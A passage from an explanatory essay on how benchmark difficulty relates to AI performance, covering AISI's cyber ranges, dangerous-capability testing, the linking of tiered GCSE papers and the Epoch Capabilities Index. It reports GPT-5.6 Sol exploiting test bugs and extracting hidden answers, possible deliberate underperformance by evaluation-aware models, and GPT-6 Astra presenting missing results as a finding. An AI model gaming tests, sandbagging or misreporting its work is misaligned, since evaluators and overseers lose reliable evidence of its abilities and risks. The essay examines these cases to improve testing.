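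Most of the correlations with machine difficulty were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, the set of competition problems. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, but −0.08 on MATH. Claude Fable 5's results on FrontierMath also suggest a weak link between a problem's assigned difficulty and its difficulty for a model, since it scored about the same on the hardest tier as on the other three.

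Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that human difficulty predicted success well, but they covered a much wider range of difficulty. Their sums ran from one digit to 100 digits, and the long ones are clearly harder. Questions within a single benchmark are much more alike, and school grade or length is a crude way to rank them.

Kordi and colleagues also tested models from the Qwen3 family, whose results had not been used to estimate the questions' difficulty. These models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the expected pattern returned when other models' results determined the ranking. This is the best evidence here for the assumption, although many of the models behind the estimates are modified versions of a few originals and so tend to fail the same questions.

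It is less help to someone deciding whether to give a model a task, who can see whether the task looks easy to a human but can't know how hard it is for models until many of them have tried it. Models can't reliably sort tasks by difficulty either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), language models predicted how hard students would find the questions in a large reading and writing test. The best result, from GPT-4.1, was an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy, perhaps because few of them were hard for it.

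### Training on one level of difficulty

Developers might also hope that training a model on hard problems will improve its performance on easy ones without extra training. To test this, Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by how difficult they are for machines. They trained seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

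The gains were largest in the neighbouring groups and shrank as the distance grew. At a large enough distance, some models did worse than before the training. Neither easy nor hard examples produced consistent gains over the whole range.

These were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and they learned by imitating example answers. Pikus and colleagues (2025) instead trained models by rewarding correct answers, and got the best results from the hardest examples. Leading developers also mix many kinds of training and would probably notice if a new model got much worse at simple tasks. Still, the experiment by Kordi's team shows that models can improve on hard tasks without improving on easy ones, so a higher score on hard tasks is weak evidence of progress on easy ones.

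### Epoch's test on its own work

The examples so far are mostly short questions, but in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to each other's work. A score is the share of the requirements a model met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

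*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

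A model that fails almost every task may still do most of the simple parts well, if passing a task means meeting all its requirements. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each. It would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. With an 82% chance on each, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time.

The 17-point gap also warrants some caution. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October round, a single task on which one model trailed by 60 points would account for a third of the gap.

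### Easier work, or work of another kind

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in October looks like a plain failure on easier work. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher would probably spot this mistake, but very few could solve even one of the Tier 4 problems, and GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 out of 41.

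But the two tasks differ in more than difficulty. A Tier 4 problem states exactly what to find and has one right answer, whereas in the experiment the model had to notice for itself that something had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues report that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

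Within one kind of work, a model sometimes succeeded on easier tasks and failed on harder ones, as expected. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. When the same model had the harder task of designing a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reached a similar view after trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the model is often at expert level but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He says this unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", but one user could easily miss simple errors that occur at a rate of one in 1,000.

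Freelance work shows the same contrast on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, which solved 88% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, completed 15.8% of the projects to a standard that a client would accept, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. These projects are not easier versions of mathematics problems, so the low score provides little evidence about whether success on hard mathematics problems implies success on easier ones.

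The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems that succeed on hard tasks struggle with different kinds of work more than with easier work. Test makers would therefore not have found what went wrong at Epoch by adding easy questions to a mathematics benchmark. Benchmarks built from office work help only partly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them and expected AI to become more useful as scores rose, but found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

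The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks but came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering.

### What strongly correlated scores leave open

However, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Model rankings matched closely across Sun and colleagues' eight mathematics benchmarks, and the pattern extends beyond mathematics. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch's index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, while Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software. The two models have different strengths, but their scores are only a few points apart.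 Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 on both Tier 4 and the freelance projects.

Correlations like these make a hard benchmark a fair guide to which model is better at easier work, but they do not measure how often that model fails at it. Suppose five models score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a hard test and 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88% on an easy one. The correlation is perfect, yet the best model gets about one in eight easy questions wrong and scores slightly lower on the easy test than on the hard one.

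Testers can measure a model's failure rate on easy tasks only by giving it easy tasks, and they need many of them to show that the rate is low. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. Old benchmarks that no longer separate the best models could supply many of these questions if someone corrected the answer keys first. If 2% of the listed answers were wrong, a model that answered all 300 questions correctly would appear to fail six.

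## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers usually want a high score on a benchmark, but a low score is reassuring when they test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They may use that low score to argue that the model is safe to release. To support this argument, they need to establish what the model cannot do, which is harder than establishing what it can do.

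### What a pass and a failure can prove

A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required, so a pass gives a lower bound on its ability. A failure gives an upper bound, provided the testers gave the model a proper chance. The difficulty of the test determines whether either bound is enough to judge if the model is dangerous.

Suppose testers are worried that a model could break into an ordinary company's network. They might give it beginners' exercises, which are easier than that, or ask it to attack an unusually secure network, which is harder.

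| | Test easier than the danger | Test harder than the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | Danger still possible | Danger confirmed |
| Model fails after a proper trial | Danger ruled out | Danger still possible |

The beginners' exercises can't rule out the danger once every new model passes them. A zero on the secure network can't rule it out either, because a model can fail there and still be good enough to attack the ordinary company. The zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Only a test about as hard as that attack would settle the question regardless of whether the model passed or failed. This reasoning assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model.

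A test with few attempts can also miss a dangerous capability. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can keep trying, and a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A proper trial also requires enough computing. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran seven models on simulated attacks. Performance kept rising with more computing across the whole range AISI tried. A model that fails with little computing may therefore succeed with more. Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score of zero as one that doesn't know how.

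Cheating can distort both bounds. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in METR's software tests and extracting hidden information about the answers. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as passes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

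A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves. An AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour. The audits make it harder to assume that a model that failed a test was trying to pass, though they are no evidence that the model hides hacking skill, which they did not measure.

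### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

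In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a lower bound, concluding that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks it already has access to. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had built a vulnerable route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it did not build one into Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

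| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
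| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's zero concealed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while Astra always did. Sol would have scored zero whether it got stuck at the start or just short of the goal. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) or different prompts.

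Easier tests don't show how far apart the two models are either. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular gave both models short, self-contained tasks. Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% of the time at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Astra scored 100% on both, and a perfect score can't give a finite estimate of ability. The models looked fairly similar on the easy tasks and as different as possible on the hard network, and the tests left a wide range of difficulty between the two uncovered.

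Although Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, it could still attack software that many people use. Irregular also tested it on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges that uses real software. Sol's success rates were low, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that every solved challenge meant compromising a current, commonly used system. The older GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the weaknesses involved.

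The zero is more informative about OpenAI's own top threshold, "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability. Sol's failure therefore supports OpenAI's decision to rate it "High" instead of "Critical", at least for the budget and prompts that AISI used.

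The range was new when the Astra models solved it, so there was no score from July to compare with. Even if a model had scored zero in July, nobody could have predicted from that score that a model released two months later would succeed every time. Progress had been similarly fast on AISI's expert-level security exercises. No model could complete one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

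### What the full score now conceals

AISI says its results are "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning a lower bound on what the models can do. Examiners would call this a ceiling effect, because a much stronger model would also have scored 12 out of 12. The success rate on even this one network is uncertain, since 12 successes in a row are consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, and 11 in a row with a rate as low as 76%.

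Scores no longer distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, but time and cost still do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can keep measuring speed after every attempt succeeds, although speed doesn't show whether either model could break into a better-protected network.

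The most important of AISI's caveats about these passes is a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Sol probably had the same advantage, in which case its failure is slightly stronger evidence of weakness than it first appears.

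Zero Energy also had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. Real defenders would have had many hours to do so. This may matter a lot, because Irregular found almost no improvement in the models' ability to evade detection. Sol succeeded at 51% of the evasion tasks and GPT-6 Astra at 52%.

Other simplifications made the network easier to attack. AISI had switched off protections that did not work in the simulation, and the network's systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. But AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

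In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but it means the scores don't show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, finding that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, since the two used different targets and AISI's caveats may explain part of the difference. But treating Irregular's result as an upper bound on attacks against all hardened networks would have led to the wrong conclusion about Zero Energy.

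### Whether partial progress gave earlier warning

AISI counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, and this count gave some warning that a model might soon finish the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished but completed 16 steps on average. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Completed attacks alone would have been weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

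But the step count was a poor guide to how soon a model would finish. Mythos Preview's average includes three attempts that completed all 32 steps, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because the failures are by definition its worse attempts. Still, models seem to have often finished once they got past the difficult middle of the attack, so a model that completes half the steps may be much more than halfway to success.

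AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting only completed attacks would have given all these models a score of zero, so counting steps is useful for ranking them.

Counting steps is harder on Zero Energy because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of them. Testers could still record milestones, such as gaining control of a particular part of the network. Irregular deals with a similar problem in FrontierCyber by estimating each challenge's difficulty beforehand and revising the estimate after seeing models' solutions and partial progress.

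AISI also had warning from its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks rated by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Even with these measures, AISI did not foresee how soon a model would beat Zero Energy. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Partial progress can show that a danger is getting closer, but even the people with the best measurements misjudged when it would arrive.

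### What developers use when their tests saturate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the report released with a new model, that these tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). ASL-4 was the next safety level up in Anthropic's framework, which sets stronger protections at each level.

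Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk that it would automate research and development was very low. The argument's form is sound, since a junior researcher's job is easier than automating research as a whole. Staff also saw the model do real work, which is closer to the dangerous capability than an automated test is.

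The staff may not have given the model a proper trial. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic thought the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job with the right supporting software. If so, the staff's everyday experience might understate what it could do. There were also only sixteen of them, and they all worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was probably right to release it under the existing protections, but that the system for deciding this had broken down.

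By September, Anthropic had added other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the model's work with that of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and considers how much the model speeds up the company's research. METR, which did outside testing, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

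Measuring how much AI speeds up research gives better evidence than asking staff, who can misjudge how much a tool helps them. But a company can only measure that AI has doubled the pace of its research after it has happened, and the purpose of a safety test is to find out beforehand.

Anthropic treats its models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The next threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold, but held that view "with some uncertainty". For Opus 5.5, it relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, because the two models differed only modestly and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Comparing each model with the last saves work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries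 over to the new one, and a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Judgements from February and September may therefore not be based on the same thresholds.

In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra saturated ExploitBench, scoring 100% on its test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI reports that it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new version leaves room to measure improvement, and its flaws are less likely to have appeared in training data. The drop doesn't show how much of the old score came from familiarity with the flaws, because the newer ones may also be harder to exploit.

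When neither a pass nor a failure shows whether a model is dangerous, its developer can treat it as dangerous. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI's results later supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. A successful attack on a hard network provided evidence that a saturated test could not have provided.

### Harder tests only for models that pass easier ones

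Running hard tests only on models that had passed the easy ones would be much like tier entry, but there is little public evidence that developers or evaluators follow such a formal rule. AISI gave Mythos Preview everything from beginners' exercises to both of its ranges. On The Last Ones, however, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got no more than 10 million tokens per attempt, while newer models got up to 100 million. The smaller budget gave the older models less chance to succeed, though they may well have failed with a larger one.

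Staging is clearer in how AISI builds its tests. It has made harder tests as models mastered the existing ones, and it warned in April that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Until a harder test is ready, every model in effect sits the lower tier, however able. With Zero Energy, building the next test took five months, more than twice the time between the releases of Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

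A single test can also have stages. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A later version completed the whole range.

A pupil whom a school wrongly enters for the foundation tier gets a result that looks normal, and so would a model that wrongly failed a first test. Nobody would run the harder test that could reveal the mistake. Testers who skipped it would be assuming that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones, which is logically the same as assuming that success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones. As GPT-4's results on paired questions showed, that assumption holds only approximately.

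The risk of missing a dangerous model depends on where testers set the pass mark. Suppose such a model has an independent 95% chance of passing each of 20 easy tasks. If it must pass all 20 before it takes the harder test, testers will miss it 64% of the time. If it only has to pass half, they will almost never miss it. A low pass mark does not help if the model fails every task for the same reason, such as a broken tool, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

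AISI has good reasons to keep using easy tests. Its narrow suite has many tasks, and AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them, so it can track progress over several years. Two ranges were too few to do this. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates their ability but keeps results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the task length at which they begin to fail. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. These results help track a trend, but a failure under such a tight limit is poor evidence that a model is safe.

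Speed is another reason to start with a simple test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on the 17th. A typical attempt on Zero Energy takes most of a day, and for GPT-6 Astra it took nearly two days. A short test can show within hours that a tool is broken or the model is refusing to take part.

Once the hard test exists, cost is a weaker reason to hold it back, because most of the effort went into building the range. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000 in computing, plus staff time. Testers can therefore use the cheap tests to check their setup and still run the hard ones on models that do badly.

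## Putting results from tests of different difficulty on one scale

On one of OCR's mathematics papers in June 2011, a grade C required 35 marks out of 60 (58%) on the foundation tier and 17 out of 60 (28%) on the higher tier (Dhawan and Wilson, 2013, *Comparing difficulty of GCSE tiered examinations using common questions*). Both boundaries can represent the same standard because the higher paper has harder questions, so the same pupil would get fewer marks on it, but it is difficult to work out how many fewer.

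### Linking two papers through common questions

Average marks can't put the two tiers on one scale, because the tiers have different candidates as well as different questions. Examiners therefore put some of the same questions on both papers. If higher-tier candidates do better on these, the difference must come from the candidates.

Suppose each paper has 40 questions, including ten that appear on both, and all candidates in a tier are equally able. The table shows the share of questions they answer correctly.

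| | 30 foundation-only questions | 10 common questions | 30 higher-only questions | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation candidates | 62% | 35% | | 55% |
| Higher candidates | | 73% | 47% | 54% |

In the one-parameter model, ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The calculation then has four steps.

1. For foundation candidates, 62% gives 0.49 and 35% gives −0.62. The same people answered both sets of questions, so the common questions must be 1.1 logits harder than the foundation-only ones.
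2. For higher candidates, 73% gives 0.99 and 47% gives −0.12, so the higher-only questions are 1.1 logits harder than the common ones.
3. With the common questions at 0, the foundation-only questions are at −1.1 and the higher-only questions at 1.1. The foundation candidates are at −0.6 and the higher candidates at 1.0.
4. Suppose a C stands for an ability of 0. A candidate at that level should get half of the common questions right, 75% of the foundation-only ones and 25% of the higher-only ones. That makes 27.5 out of 40 on the foundation paper, or 69%, and 12.5 on the higher paper, or 31%.

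A C at 69% on one paper would therefore be the same grade as a C at 31% on the other. Ability differed by 1.6 logits, even though the averages for the whole papers were nearly equal, at 55% and 54%.

Real candidates within a tier vary, so Dhawan and Wilson fitted the model to every answer from both papers at once. With either method, the link fails if a common question is harder for one group for reasons other than ability. Common questions often come at the end of the foundation paper and the start of the higher one, so some foundation candidates may run out of time. If that reduced their score on the common questions from 35% to 30%, the same calculation would put the foundation boundary at 72% instead of 69%.

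The questions used to link two tiers need to be identical, because similar questions can differ in difficulty. In one science examination, both tiers asked candidates to label the same picture of a microscope, but the foundation paper gave them a list of words to choose from, which made the question much easier.

The model also assumes that both papers measure the same ability, but schools don't teach foundation pupils some of the higher content, so a foundation pupil at the C standard might well score below 31% on the higher paper. The link compares the standards of two grades and does not predict how a pupil would do on an examination they hadn't been prepared for.

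### How examiners judge easy and hard papers

When the GCSE began, most examining groups planned to grade each combination of papers separately and rely on examiners to recognise the same standard in each. Cresswell and Good tested whether examiners could do this in a 1987 conference paper, reprinted in AQA's *Inside Assessment* (2018). They set experimental examinations in history and physics, each with four papers of rising difficulty. In each subject, eight experienced judges worked in two teams and chose the lowest mark that deserved each grade.

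The two teams mostly agreed. But in five of the six comparisons between neighbouring papers, more of the candidates who had sat both reached a given grade on the easier one. Of those who sat the two hardest history papers, 43% reached a C on the easier of the two and 23% on the harder.

Cresswell and Good also compared the final grades that 99 candidates would have received from two combinations of papers. Sixty-six candidates got the same grade from both, 27 did better on the easier combination and six did better on the harder one. If the two combinations had been equally demanding, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

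Researchers call this the Good and Cresswell effect, and often describe it as judges being too severe on work from harder papers. The experiment shows only that the standards differed, so the judges may instead have been too lenient on the easier papers.

Cresswell and Good offer an explanation based partly on watching the judges. When setting the boundary for a C, the judges concentrated on questions that a borderline C candidate would partly succeed on. On an easy paper, such a candidate also gets many marks from the simpler questions, and the judges did not raise the boundary enough to allow for this. On a hard paper, they expected the candidate to get more marks from the hardest questions than was realistic.

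They also considered that the judges might not have made a mistake. If a grade requires several skills and each paper tests only some of them, more candidates may truly meet the requirements tested on the easier paper, but the same grade would still mean different things on the two papers.

In *Placing candidates who take differentiated papers on a common grade scale*, Good and Cresswell compared separate grading with two ways of adjusting marks for difficulty before grading. The two adjustments gave very similar grades, but a substantial proportion of candidates got a different grade under separate grading.

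In *Maintaining standards*, Benton and Bramley caution against applying the result too widely. Examiners who misjudge the enormous difference in difficulty between tiers might still cope with the small changes from one year to the next. *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, a Cambridge paper, cites a 2020 English literature experiment which suggested that the problem does not always arise. But the original finding is directly relevant to tiered papers.

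Evidence from actual GCSEs is consistent with this. In *Fears for tiers*, Wheadon and Béguin (2010) used item response theory to compare the standards of the two tiers on some assessments, and concluded that foundation candidates were probably getting better grades than they deserved and higher-tier candidates worse ones.

Suppose examiners in the invented example set the foundation boundary for a C at 65% instead of 69%. A mark of 65% on the foundation paper is equivalent to 28% on the higher paper, where the boundary for a C is 31%. A higher-tier candidate with 29% would miss a C that an equally able foundation candidate would get, so schools would have a reason to enter borderline pupils for foundation.

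### Common questions in OCR's papers

Dhawan and Wilson collected the grade C boundaries for 81 pairs of foundation and higher papers from OCR's June 2011 examinations. OCR aimed to set the C boundary at 85% of the marks on foundation papers and 40% on higher papers. The average boundary was close to the target on higher papers, at 42%, but only 66% on foundation papers. In every pair, the boundary was higher on the foundation paper, by between 8 and 43 percentage points.

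They then examined six pairs in detail.

| Subject | C boundary, foundation | C boundary, higher | Common questions, share of each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44% | 35% | 28% and 29% |
| Additional applied science | 67% | 50% | 35% and 38% |
| Applied science | 62% | 38% | 41% and 41% |
| Physics | 52% | 28% | 27% and 29% |
| Mathematics | 58% | 28% | 17% and 19% |
| ICT | 53% | 18% | 50% and 62% |

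A narrow gap can mean that the foundation paper was too hard, the higher paper was too easy, or examiners put a boundary in the wrong place. In biology, the questions seem to have been the cause, since those unique to the foundation paper were about as hard as those unique to the higher paper. ICT had the widest gap and the clearest difference in difficulty between its papers, but its two groups of candidates were almost equally able. Dhawan and Wilson thought tiers were redundant in ICT and additional applied science.

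Most of the common questions had about the same relative difficulty on both tiers, which supports their use for linking. The exceptions were mainly in applied science and physics. The link in mathematics is weaker than this suggests, because common questions made up less than 20% of each paper, the minimum that textbooks recommend. A large share of common questions matters most when the groups differ in ability, as groups entered for different tiers are meant to.

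The study did not work out where the boundaries should have been, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Wheadon and Béguin. It found that boards concentrated on keeping standards steady from year to year and might give little weight to comparisons between tiers. Dhawan and Wilson recommended using linking results when setting the overlapping grades.

Boards now depend less on examiners' judgement than they did in 1987. In the practice AQA described in 2018, the board uses statistics to suggest a boundary, and examiners look at scripts within a narrow range around it, often just five marks. This limits how far the Good and Cresswell effect can move a boundary. But examiners are unlikely to catch a mistake in the statistics. In one experiment, researchers gave judges a wrong boundary and very few noticed.

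Statistical predictions do not by themselves make a grade equally hard to get on both tiers. Exam boards base them on how similar pupils did in an earlier year, so if a C was too easy to get on the foundation tier that year, the predictions would tend to preserve the advantage. Only a comparison between the tiers could reveal it. The 2010 and 2013 studies covered the old letter grades, so they don't show whether a grade 4 is easier to get on today's foundation papers.

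### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Two AI models often have no benchmark in common, because developers drop old tests and older models are never tested on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes such models comparable by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them, whereas GCSE examiners use shared questions to link groups of candidates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, describes the method.

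The index treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question. Epoch AI gives the equation as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it differs between benchmarks.

Suppose an old model scored 40% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 60% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 80% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 8.5 points below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are 22.3 points apart. The old model is 4.1 points below the easy benchmark and the new model is 4.1 points above the hard one, so the new model is about 30 points above the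 old one. In practice Epoch also has to estimate the slopes, and it uses many models to do so.

The equation depends only on differences, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's index score is the average of its range, and Epoch reports it with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty than the previous one.

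Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On 23 October 2026, Epoch AI put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch listed Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. Fable 5.1 had gained two points and Astra three without a new version of either. Epoch recalculates the index as results arrive, and a new result for one model can shift the estimates for others, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little.

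### What happens to the index near the top

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "Saturation-proof". This is true when any single benchmark saturates, because the index can still compare models that one test no longer separates, provided that harder tests do. It can also place a model that has mastered one benchmark and fails at the next, if other benchmarks cover the levels in between.

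How much you can learn from a score depends on the benchmark's slope. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The table applies Epoch's equation to both. The last two rows use Epoch's starting guess for a typical benchmark, which is that a score near 50% typically differs from the equation's prediction by ten percentage points.

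| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
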